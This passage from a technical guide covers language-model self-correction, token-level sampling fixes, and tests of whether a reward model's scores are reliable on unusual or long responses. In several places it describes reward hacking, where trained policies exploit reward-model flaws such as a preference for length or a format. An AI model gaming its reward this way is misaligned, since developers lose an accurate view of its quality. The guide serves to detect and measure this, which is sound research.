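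1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training and was small or negative in reasoning models.

The 64.5% was measured on inserted errors, some as simple as "1 + 1 = 3", so it is not the share of real mistakes that models overlook. Tsui also collected models' own errors that they had left uncorrected. When the same errors came from the user, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

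Training data seem to explain much of the blind spot. Most examples in ordinary collections of example answers contain no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the median example in two large collections written by reasoning models contains 30 or more. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, almost level with that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

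But every item in this benchmark contains an error, whereas in practice nobody knows in advance whether an answer is wrong. Anyone who adds "Wait" should therefore count how many right answers it turns into wrong ones. Another option is to paste the answer into a new conversation as if the user had written it. The error may still do some harm there, as the wrong drafts did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

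The method of Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, replaces tokens instead of adding a correction later. In its simplest form it works on two neighboring tokens:

1. The model writes both tokens as usual.
2. It draws the first token again, given the prefix and the second token.
3. It draws the second token again, given the prefix and the new first token.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 or moves on.

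Suppose the model has written "Canberra is an planned". Given "planned", "a" is far more probable than "an", so step 2 replaces "an" with "a". The method relies on a token being easier to predict when the next one is known. Ordinary models have not learned to predict a token from a later one, so Gat and colleagues moved a small share of tokens out of order in the last 100 billion of the one trillion tokens they used to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

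They report relative gains of 5% to 10% on common benchmarks, but some of the gain comes from the changed training rather than from redrawing tokens. The table gives scores in percent, and the last column shows scores with one and a half rounds of redrawing.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Changed training, no redrawing | Changed training, redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (Python programs) | 25.6 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
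| GSM8K | 35.2 | 35.5 | 37.5 |
| Java programs | 37.9 | 38.3 | 41.1 |
| C++ programs | 28.5 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| PHP programs | 28.5 | 26.1 | 25.5 |

Redrawing accounts for most of the gain on GSM8K and Java and none of it on C++, while PHP scores got worse. Each entry is the best score from three temperatures, so differences of about a point mean little. Redrawing takes extra computation for every token, and Gat and colleagues saw no practical benefit from a window of three tokens. The method suits errors that the next token exposes, so it won't repair "Sydney" if the first sign of trouble comes a paragraph later.

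Erasing a longer stretch makes more sense for faulty reasoning. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) does this during reinforcement learning, in a method called erasable reinforcement learning. The model writes a solution in segments, which are 1,024 tokens long by default. The software measures the model's uncertainty about the next token across each segment, using its average, its peak and how sharply it fluctuated. If the uncertainty is clearly higher than in other attempts at the same problem, the software deletes the segment and the model rewrites it from the same prefix. The threshold for deletion rises with each retry, and the software keeps the last retry however uncertain it is.

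An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 44.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 41.4% for the best of the other reinforcement learning methods tested. Its lead on AIME 2026 was only half a percentage point. Allowing five retries instead of one raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.9% to 44.8%. Segments of 512 tokens worked best, at 45.2%. Segments of 4,096 tokens gave 42.3%, probably because an error can spread further before the check. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts did not improve consistently.

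The trigger responds to the model's uncertainty, so the software keeps a confidently wrong "Sydney" and may delete a correct but unusual step. If a solution has eight segments, each wrong 10% of the time, 43% of solutions are entirely right. If the trigger flags half of the wrong segments and a tenth of the right ones, a single retry lowers the error rate per segment to 6.4% and raises the share of correct solutions to 59%. If it flags half of both, the error rate stays at 10%. The SALT results are a reason for caution here, because confidence was often a poor guide to which parts of an answer were right. A developer can check the trigger by testing whether deleted segments are wrong more often than kept ones.

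### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What a tester finds | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Text collapses as the temperature rises | Draws from the tail | A lower temperature or truncated sampling |
| Accuracy improves when the tester corrects the prefix | Self-conditioning | On-policy distillation, reinforcement learning or written reasoning |
| The model catches the error in a new conversation but not in its own answer | The self-correction blind spot | "Wait", a separate review or a reasoning model |
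| The next word exposes the slip | A local error | Corrector Sampling |
| Facts are wrong even after a correct prefix | Missing knowledge | Looking the facts up, or better training data |
| Some error remains however much data the developer adds | Misspecification or poor optimization | A larger model, or less weight on rare prompts |

If a program can check each step, as with formal proofs, checking and retrying as described earlier is usually better than any of these.

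After applying a remedy, the tester should repeat the experiment with corrected and corrupted prefixes, because a higher overall score may only mean that the model makes its first mistake later, while a mistake still does as much damage as before. A later first mistake may be enough for short answers, but a long response will probably contain a mistake anyway, so the model's ability to recover matters more.

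## Deciding whether a response lies within a reward model's training support

A better response does not necessarily get a more reliable score. To judge the score's reliability, a reader needs to know whether the response resembles those the reward model was trained on. Dai and colleagues propose fitting a language model to those training responses and using it to compute the probability of each token in the new response. If any token has a probability near zero, they treat the response as outside the training support. The test is easy to run, but on long responses it flags a lot of harmless text.

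### Why one token decides

As before, β(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability of the next token under the distribution of responses in the reward model's comparisons. A response is unsupported if any of its tokens has zero probability under β.

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole response under β is the product

β(y | x) = ∏ β(y_t | x, y_<t), with t running from 1 to T.

Suppose 100 of the training responses answer the question about Australia's capital, 90 with "It is Canberra" and 10 with "It is Sydney". After "It is", β assigns probability 0.9 to "Canberra", 0.1 to "Sydney" and zero to "Melbourne". Any response that begins "It is Melbourne", such as "It is Melbourne, a coastal city", therefore has a zero in its product, so the whole product is zero no matter what comes later.

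"It is Sydney" is false but supported, because annotators compared it with "It is Canberra", so the reward model could learn to rank it lower. A reward model doesn't generate text, so any error in its score for "It is Melbourne" comes from extrapolation from other responses. Extrapolation can also succeed, since a reward model that learned to mark down "Sydney" may mark down "Melbourne" too. An unsupported token therefore shows only that the training data don't directly back the score. The score may still be right, although Dai and colleagues found scores less accurate on such responses.

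In practice, β has to mean the distribution the training responses were drawn from, which a language model can estimate by generalizing from them. Defining β by counting the responses themselves would be too strict, because almost any new response of a few hundred tokens, even a typical one, soon reaches a prefix that no training response shares.

### Running the test

Reward models usually lack the language-model head, the part of a language model that outputs next-token probabilities. Dai and colleagues keep it alongside the scoring layer, in a design they call ScoreLM. The procedure is as follows:

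1. Take a pretrained language model, keep its language-model head and add a scoring layer.
2. Train the model on the comparisons, using a loss that covers both the scores and the next-token probabilities.
3. Run the prompt and the response through the trained model once, which gives the score and the value of β for every token.
4. Flag every token for which β is below 0.0001. A single flag makes the response unsupported.

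The loss in step 2, averaged over the comparisons and their tokens, is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − α log β(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. The part with σ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the part with β is the ordinary next-token loss. Dai and colleagues set the weight α to 0.01. If the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.5 and the next-token loss is 2, the added term contributes only 0.02. They tried this on three reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and keeping the head hardly affected the accuracy of the scores.

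Someone who already has an ordinary reward model can fit a separate language model to the same comparisons. Without access to those comparisons, they cannot estimate β directly.

The fitted β may also assign too much probability to responses unlike those in the comparisons. It starts from a model trained on general text, and light training on the comparisons may not remove what that model learned from general text. In the earlier example, every programming answer in the comparisons was in Python, but a β that still gives Haskell a probability of 1% will let the Haskell function pass. A tester can check for this problem by running the test on a few responses of a kind known to be missing from the comparisons. If the test flags none of them, β has not learned the limits of the reward model's training data.

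### Why the threshold cannot be zero

A language model computes its probabilities by exponentiating a number for each token and dividing by the total, so every token gets a probability above zero. A threshold of exactly zero would therefore never flag anything. The −log p loss also discourages very small probabilities, as described earlier.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution over the whole vocabulary, which gives a rough idea of where a threshold should lie. If smoothing accounts for at most 20% of the probability and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, an unsupported token gets a probability of at most about 0.2 / 50,000, or 0.000004, so any token above that level must be supported.

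The threshold of 0.0001 is 25 times as high, so under these assumptions it flags some supported tokens. But real models don't spread their errors evenly. After "It is", a model that has never been given "Melbourne" as an answer will still assign it much more probability than "xylophone", because Melbourne is also an Australian city. A higher threshold catches more of these plausible but unsupported tokens, but also flags more supported ones. Dai and colleagues' training results were similar for thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001.

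No threshold on β's probabilities can separate supported tokens from unsupported ones if an unsupported token has a higher probability than a supported one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) points out the same problem in sampling, where any cutoff that removes a bad token also removes every good token with a lower probability. Suppose β gives 0.00005 to a rare word that does occur in such responses and 0.0002 to a formatting symbol that never does. Every threshold that flags the symbol also flags the word.

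Such mistakes are most likely among rare tokens. In experiments with artificial languages, LeBrun and colleagues found that models gave too little probability to rare but valid sequences, even with more training data, and too much to sequences that were not typical of the language. The support test depends on these small probabilities, so a value just below the threshold is weak evidence that a response lies outside the training support.

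### Why an average misses the token

The obvious alternative is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average of −log p over all tokens. Suppose a response has 500 tokens and β gives each a probability of 0.5. Its perplexity is 2.00. If one token's probability then falls to 0.000001, the perplexity becomes

exp((499 × 0.693 + 13.816) / 500) = 2.05.

A 500-token response with one token at probability 0.000001 and the rest at 0.5 has about the same perplexity as a 500-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.487. Perplexity therefore can't distinguish one extremely unlikely token from 500 slightly less predictable ones. The lowest token probability can, because the one unlikely token lowers it from 0.5 to 0.000001.

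Averaging over only the least likely tokens is a compromise between taking the minimum and averaging over all tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) averages log-probabilities over the least likely k% of tokens to guess whether a text was in a model's training data. In the example, the least likely 1% is five tokens, and the odd token lowers the geometric mean of their probabilities from 0.5 to 0.036. With k = 20, the geometric mean falls only to 0.44. A small k makes the odd token easy to detect while relying less on a single value than the minimum does.

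Perplexity is also a poor way to detect text that is unfamiliar as a whole, because fluent, predictable text gets a low perplexity wherever it comes from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) measured the perplexity of a summarization model trained on XSUM, a collection of news articles, and then applied to other news collections. The values for XSUM and the other collections overlapped heavily, and perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on XSUM articles.

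Unlike the minimum, the average can detect a response made up of many moderately improbable tokens. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.001, the response passes the support test because no token is below 0.0001. But its perplexity is 1,000, which no normal response would reach.

### More false flags in longer responses

Even typical responses contain a few very improbable tokens. If harmless tokens fall below the threshold at a rate of f per token, independently of one another, the chance that a harmless response of T tokens gets at least one flag is

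1 − (1 − f)^T.

This is the same formula as the one for error-free responses, with false flags in place of errors. The table assumes that the test falsely flags one harmless token in 10,000 (f = 0.0001). The last column shows the value of f at which the test would flag only 5% of harmless responses.

| Length in tokens | Harmless responses flagged | Rate needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
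| 2,000 | 18% | 1 in 39,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 195,000 |

A flag is weak evidence that a 10,000-token response is unsupported. If one response in ten is unsupported and the test catches all of these, 69% of flagged responses are unsupported at 512 tokens, but only 15% are at 10,000 tokens. Dai and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens in their reinforcement learning runs, so this problem would have been less severe for them.

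The true rate of harmless flags could be higher than one in 10,000. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen3 base model assigned a probability of 0.01 or less to 7.8% of the tokens in its own samples, or about 39 tokens in a 500-token response. Their cutoff is 100 times the one used in the support test, and the share of tokens may not fall in proportion to the cutoff. If it did, the rate would be 0.078%, and about a third of harmless 512-token responses would get at least one flag.

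The simplest correction is to lower the threshold for longer responses. The tester sets aside some of the responses from the comparisons before fitting β, computes β for all their tokens, and finds the value below which only the desired share of tokens falls. For 10,000-token responses, that share is one in 195,000. Estimating the threshold takes a lot of data, because only about 51 of every 10 million tokens fall below it.

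Another correction is to keep the threshold and require more flags. With f = 0.0001, a harmless 10,000-token response gets one flag on average, and the chance of four or more is about 2%. But this rule lets a response with one truly unsupported token pass, which contradicts the argument that one is enough. Lowering the threshold is consistent with that argument, but it misses unsupported tokens to which β gives slightly too much probability. Both corrections assume that false flags are independent. If they tend to occur together, a safer method is to choose the threshold that flags 5% of complete held-out responses of about the same length as the one being tested.

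If the comparisons contain no responses of about that length, that is the more important finding, because a reward model trained on answers of a few hundred tokens has to extrapolate to score one of 10,000 tokens, even if each token is ordinary.

### Rare names, typos and open-ended positions

Many false flags come from words that are rare in any text. An answer about Canberra's river may be flagged for "Molonglo" or for the misspelling "Canbera", though neither should make a good reward model's score less reliable. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023), which tries to detect whether a book was in a model's training data, argues that rare tokens get low probabilities whether or not the model has trained on the text. It therefore adjusts each probability for how rare the token is.

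The tester can compare β with a general language model that has not been trained on the comparisons. To use illustrative numbers, if β gives "Molonglo" 0.00005 and the general model gives it 0.00006, the name is about equally rare in both, so the flag is probably harmless. If β gives the first Haskell token 0.00002 and the general model gives it 0.02, that token is a thousand times rarer in the reward model's data than in ordinary text, which is a reason to doubt the score. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes a similar ratio that replaces the general model with one trained on text with added noise. The ratio should supplement the threshold rather than replace it, because random characters are improbable under both models and would pass a test based on the ratio alone.

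A fixed threshold also fails where many different words could come next. If 20,000 words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.00005, and the test flags every one of them. This is not a far-fetched case. According to Hewitt and colleagues, top-p sampling with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand words after the prompt "The". Their solution for sampling is a threshold that falls when the next word is hard to predict:

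η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h)),

where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. With ε = 0.0001 and 20,000 equally likely words, exp(−h) is 0.00005 and the threshold drops to 0.0000005, so all of them pass. Where one word is nearly certain, exp(−h) is close to 1 and the threshold stays at 0.0001.

A different way to adjust for context is to measure how surprising a token is relative to the alternatives. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes a method called Min-K%++, which takes the token's log-probability, subtracts the mean log-probability at that position and divides by the standard deviation. A token with probability 0.0001 has a log-probability of −9.2. If the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 1, the score is −8.2, which is extreme. If the mean is −8 and the standard deviation is 2, the score is −0.6, which is ordinary. *Right Answer,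 Wrong Tokens* (2026) applies the same reasoning to finding errors in the text itself. It treats an improbable token as a likely error when the model was confident about the next token, but possibly as harmless exploration when the model was uncertain.

### Responses that pass when they shouldn't

False statements such as "It is Sydney" can pass the test. A response can also be unlike the training data even though all its tokens are common, which is a more serious problem for the score. If a model writes the same polite sentence 50 times, the repetition makes each further copy predictable, so β may give every token a high probability even though no annotator would have compared such responses.

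Reward over-optimization can also happen with familiar features. In experiments reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), about 8% of the responses in the preference data had a certain format, but after training against reward models, about half of the policy's outputs had it. Most of the tokens that produce this format are presumably supported, since the format occurs in the data. Testing one response at a time can't show that the policy uses the format more often, so a developer has to compare the frequency of such features across many responses.

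The test also doesn't address unfamiliar prompts, a limitation Dai and colleagues acknowledge. If every prompt in the comparisons was about programming and a user asks about a drug interaction, the reward model may be unable to score any response reliably. The test may still pass a fluent answer, because β estimates each token given the prompt and has to extrapolate when the prompt is new. The added loss covers only response tokens, so it doesn't teach the model which prompts are typical. The tester should check the prompt separately, for instance by looking for similar prompts in the comparisons. If there are none, the score may be unreliable even when the test flags nothing.

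### Distance between hidden states

Instead of token probabilities, a detector can use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each token. A common method averages the hidden states over a response to get one point, z, and measures how far it lies from the training responses. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the training points and Σ describes how widely they spread in each direction. A step in a direction in which training responses vary a lot counts for less than an equal step in a direction in which they hardly vary.

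Averaging causes the same problem here as with perplexity. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token sequences in which each token has a two-number hidden state. Familiar sequences have one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar ones have one near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can distinguish them. The paper's method, also called AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

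Several detectors were tested on a model trained to summarize XSUM news articles and then given text from four other collections, including Reddit posts. The table shows average results for the detectors that use the model's output. The middle column is the chance that a detector rates a random XSUM case as more familiar than a random case from the other collections; guessing would give 50%. The last column is the share of cases from the other collections that pass when the threshold lets 95% of XSUM cases pass.

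| Detector | Correct ranking | Foreign cases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64% | 63% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86% | 42% |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 88% | 39% |
| AP-OOD | 96% | 16% |

Hidden states are clearly more informative than perplexity here. But the foreign texts differed from the familiar ones throughout, so the results don't show whether any of these detectors would flag one odd token in a long response.

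Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the training responses form a single cluster, which *Rainproof* (2022) shows is false for text generation. If a reward model's data consist of programs and poems, μ lies between the two groups. A mixture of code and verse could then be closer to μ than any training response.

With a reward model, it makes sense to use its own hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses them to measure how far each response is from those the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and converts the distance into a p-value. Very small p-values mark outliers, and the paper found that these matched reward-hacked responses, which exploit flaws in the reward model. Each response gets one p-value however long it is, so false flags don't automatically multiply with length as they do in the token test, but the p-value doesn't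 show which part of the response is unusual.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical responses. The prediction error is large for unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of it from the reward score. To test this, they had a model write up to 512 answers to each question and selected the one with the highest score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selecting by the reward model's score alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1%. Predicting the reward model's hidden states worked better than predicting those of a random network, so it seems to help if the small network predicts the same features that the score is based on.

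On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 1.7% with the score alone, 11.0% with the score and the penalty, and 22.1% with the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer. Adding the score to the penalty therefore halved accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained their predictor on the language model's own answers to GSM8K rather than on the reward model's comparisons, so it measures whether an answer is typical of that language model, which may differ from whether β supports it.

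### Disagreement among reward models

A developer can also train several reward models on the same comparisons, usually with different random starting points, and treat disagreement among their scores as a warning. This works reasonably well when the responses are similar in quality and resemble the training data. *Helping or Herding?* explains why it can fail far from the training data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. If four of them learned that longer answers tend to be better, they might score a padded 3,000-token answer at 3.0, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.2, and the close agreement would hide their shared mistake. In the paper's experiments, training against an ensemble of reward models still doubled the length of the outputs on one task.

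Reward models can disagree more about responses that are closer to their training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Qwen3 model on preference data, with increasingly strong penalties for departing from its starting version. They then trained each against the average score of three reward models. The version with the strongest penalty wrote the responses closest to the reward models' training data, as measured by averaged hidden states. Yet the reward models disagreed most about that version, with an average spread in their scores of 2.09, compared with 2.03 and 1.80 for the others. Three versions would fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so the pattern may be a coincidence. It could also arise because averaging the hidden states masked unusual tokens, or because the reward models disagreed about close calls between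 familiar responses.

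## Testing a reward model on long responses

A tester has to compare a reward model's choices with those of a better judge to find out whether the model's scores on unusual responses are wrong. Dai and colleagues did this for supported and unsupported responses, and their experiment is the main evidence that reward models are less accurate on responses with unsupported tokens.

### Accuracy on supported and unsupported responses

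Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so Dai and colleagues used a larger reward model, called the gold model, as the better judge. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learned to imitate it. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers trained the gold model, a version of Llama 3 8B, on 57,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat responses.
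2. The gold model relabeled 30,000 pairs.
3. Three proxies, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, learned from the new labels.
4. Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, went through reinforcement learning on a proxy's score, with a limit of 512 tokens and no KL penalty.
5. The researchers paired each response from this training with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one.

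They ran the training three times with different random seeds. The table shows how often the proxy agreed with the gold model.

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% | 15.8 |
| Average | 74.1% | 59.8% | 14.3 |

On supported responses, the proxy was about as accurate as on comparisons held out from its training data. On unsupported responses, it was clearly less accurate but still better than guessing, which would give 50%. Its advantage over guessing fell from 24.1 percentage points to 9.8, so the claim that unsupported tokens "invalidate the reward model" is too strong for a typical unsupported response. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were only three runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average drop extends from about 3 to 25 points.

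### Other explanations for the gap

Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so they came disproportionately from its later stages. This alone could produce a difference in accuracy between supported and unsupported responses. Suppose the proxy agrees with the gold model 75% of the time early in training and 55% late in training, regardless of support. If 20 of 100 early responses and 80 of 100 late ones are unsupported, accuracy is 71% on supported responses and 59% on unsupported ones, a 12-point gap even though support has no effect.

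Late responses differ from early ones in several ways that could affect the result. Without a KL penalty, responses grew toward the maximum length, so the unsupported ones were probably longer, and the limit may have cut some of them off mid-sentence. The average number of unsupported tokens per response also rose sharply, so many unsupported responses probably contained several, and the result doesn't show the effect of a single one. Dai and colleagues did not vary one token while keeping the rest of the response fixed.

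Training also selects for the proxy's mistakes, because it makes responses with high proxy scores more common, including those the proxy overrates. Suppose that late in training the proxy scores the new response above the starting model's in every pair. Its accuracy is then the share of pairs in which the gold model also scores the new response higher. If the policy has improved on only 59% of prompts, the proxy's accuracy is 59%, whatever tokens the responses contain.

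Some of the disagreements may be the gold model's errors. It was trained on the same kind of chat data as the proxy, so a response unlike the proxy's training data may be unlike the gold model's too. Dai and colleagues acknowledge another difference from real use: people's preferences vary more than a model's.

The responses were also short by present standards. The plot of mean lengths covers 100 to 300 tokens, whereas a research report from a current model can exceed 10,000. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 also made rare tokens more frequent than at ordinary settings.

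### How a single accuracy figure misleads

Developers usually report one accuracy figure for a reward model, measured on held-out comparisons. If a share u of the responses it will have to score is unsupported, the averages above give an accuracy of

74.1% × (1 − u) + 59.8% × u.

This is 74% with no unsupported responses and about 63% with u = 0.8. The drop comes only from the different mix of responses, since the reward model and its accuracy within each group are the same.

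For the same reason, a better reward model can get a lower score. Suppose a second model is 3 points more accurate than the first on both supported and unsupported responses. If its developer tests it on a set in which 80% of responses are unsupported, it scores 66%, while the first model scores 74% on a fully supported set.

Longer responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token. If one token in 1,000 is unsupported, 39% of 500-token responses contain at least one, compared with 86% of 2,000-token responses. Expected accuracy then drops from 68% at 500 tokens to 62% at 2,000, even if length has no effect among responses with unsupported tokens or among those without them. A tester who sorts responses only by length would wrongly attribute this drop to length, so testers need to sort the results both by length and by whether the response contains an unsupported token.

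### A test protocol

No published experiment covers long responses, support and single tokens together, but a tester can combine them as follows:

1. Sample responses from the policy whose responses the reward model will score, with the same temperature and length limit as in actual use.
2. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, obtain a trusted label for the better one.
3. Sort the pairs by length and by support.
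4. Change one token in some of the responses, keep everything else fixed, and score them again.
5. Report the accuracy in each group with its uncertainty.

The samples have to come from the current policy because more data from an older one doesn't solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences exactly, training finds the best compromise for the responses in its data. That compromise is generally not the best one for a changed policy's responses, even with unlimited data from the old policy.

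A tester can reuse old labels by giving more weight to old responses that the new policy would be likely to write, but this becomes impractical when responses are long. The correct weight for a response is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If every token of a 500-token response is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy, the weight is 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10²⁰, so one response could outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues mention ways to flatten such weights, but these introduce a bias.

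Scores can stay about as accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model using a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and compared the estimates with an answer key on all 25,600 responses in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. Responses grew longer, but their rewards did not rise. This comparison is a good example for the protocol to follow because it tests the reward on the policy's own answers as they change. But answer keys exist only for questions with definite answers, and an average can hide errors that cancel out, such as overrating long answers and underrating short ones.

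Without an answer key, the labels can be the weakest part of the test. Suppose the reward model is right with probability a, the judge who supplies the labels is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent. The measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent of the judge's, it will agree with the judge on 74% of pairs when the judge errs on 10%, and on 62% when the judge errs on 30%. If the judge makes more mistakes on long responses, the reward model will therefore seem to get worse with length even if it doesn't. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, such as a preference for length, the measured accuracy can instead be too high.

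Experts are therefore a better choice than another model when the budget allows. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used expert annotations of 640 research reports, averaging about 10,000 tokens each. The annotations cost about $2,260, or $3.50 per report.

The tester should compare supported and unsupported responses from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) to remove the effect of training stage. The two responses in a pair should also be similar in length. In the *Long-form RewardBench* test set (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), the better responses average 3,208 tokens and the worse ones 2,741, so a reward model could gain accuracy there just by preferring longer text.

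The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent pairs is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 100 pairs per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between accuracies of 74% and 60% is 13 points, nearly as large as the difference. With 400 per group, it is about 6 points. Testing each combination of two support groups and four length bands with 400 pairs requires 3,200 pairs. At the price above, labeling the 6,400 responses would cost about $23,000. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs.

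Testers should also decide in advance how to count ties. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half correct, while Huang and colleagues count it as wrong. The choice matters most for generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdict as text and often give several responses the same score. On Huang and colleagues' test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 73.6% accuracy when it picked the best response directly, but only 40.8% when it scored each response separately.

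The results apply only to the policy that wrote the samples, so the test needs repeating as training continues. Between tests, developers can track the distribution of scores and examine responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning, recommends.

### Changing one token

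Sorting responses by support still can't show that the unsupported token caused a wrong score. For that, the tester has to change the token and nothing else. *DynaCF* (2026) gives suitable measures, although its own edits change the formatting, length or tone of the preferred response rather than one token. Let y⁺ be the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and y′ an edited copy of y⁺. The margins before and after the edit are

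m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and m′ = r(x, y′) − r(x, y⁻).

The tester records the size of the change, |m − m′|, and whether the preference flips, meaning that m′ falls below zero. The size of the change doesn't depend on y⁻, which cancels out. Whether the preference flips does depend on y⁻, so a small change can flip a close pair and a large one may leave a clear preference intact.

Any edit may move the score a little, so the unsupported token needs a comparison. Take the response "It is Canberra, a planned city", and suppose that "designed" is supported in place of "planned" but the rare word "preplanned" is not. Three edited copies are useful:

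| Edit | Purpose | What a reliable reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| "planned" to "designed" | Supported word, same meaning | Hardly changes the score |
| "planned" to "preplanned" | Unsupported word, same meaning | Hardly changes the score |
| "Canberra" to "Sydney" | Supported word, false statement | Lowers the score |

Suppose the original scores 2.0 and the rejected response 0.5, a margin of 1.5. If the copy with the supported word, "designed", scores 1.9, the margin falls only to 1.4. If the copy with the unsupported word, "preplanned", scores 0.3, the margin falls to −0.2 and the preference flips, because the rejected response now scores higher. If this happens in many responses, unsupported tokens by themselves make scores unreliable. If "preplanned" causes no more flips than "designed", the gap that Dai and colleagues found must have other causes, such as length, training stage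 or the combined effect of many unsupported tokens.

The tester must leave the later tokens unchanged. If the policy wrote a new ending after "preplanned", that ending might really be worse, and a lower score would be correct. The tester should also repeat the support test on each edited copy, because changing one token changes the probability of every token after it under β and may leave a later word unsupported too.

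A test should place the same edit at the beginning, middle and end of responses of several lengths, because position can affect whether a reward model detects an error. Huang and colleagues found this in a similar experiment with phrases instead of single tokens. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of a response and a comparable true or harmless statement at the same point in another. Their 7,200 pairs cover lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. A Skywork reward model with a scoring layer detected errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones. GPT-4o, acting as a generative reward model, did worst with errors in the middle.

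Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, varied single tokens, but only in one-token responses. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer, up to about 256,000 tokens per model. The models tended to overvalue common tokens and often disagreed with each other. One gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "Love" 4.28, so even capitalization affected the score. A single token could have a much smaller effect in a 2,000-token response, where it is only a small part of the content.

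*reWordBench* (2025) is closer to ordinary use. It rewords existing test items in ways that should preserve the correct ranking, then measures the change in accuracy. None of these studies changes a single unsupported token in a long response.

### Reward models that depend on exact wording

The design of a reward model affects how much the exact tokens matter. A language model can act as a reward model without a scoring layer, in which case its score comes from how far training on preferences has changed the probability of the response:

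r(x, y) = c × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π is the trained model, π_ref its starting version and c a constant. This is called an implicit reward model, and the usual design with a scoring layer is called an explicit one. By the chain rule, the implicit score is a sum with one term per token. If training has made "preplanned" ten times less probable at its position, that word alone lowers the score by 2.3c, even if the sentence means the same as before.

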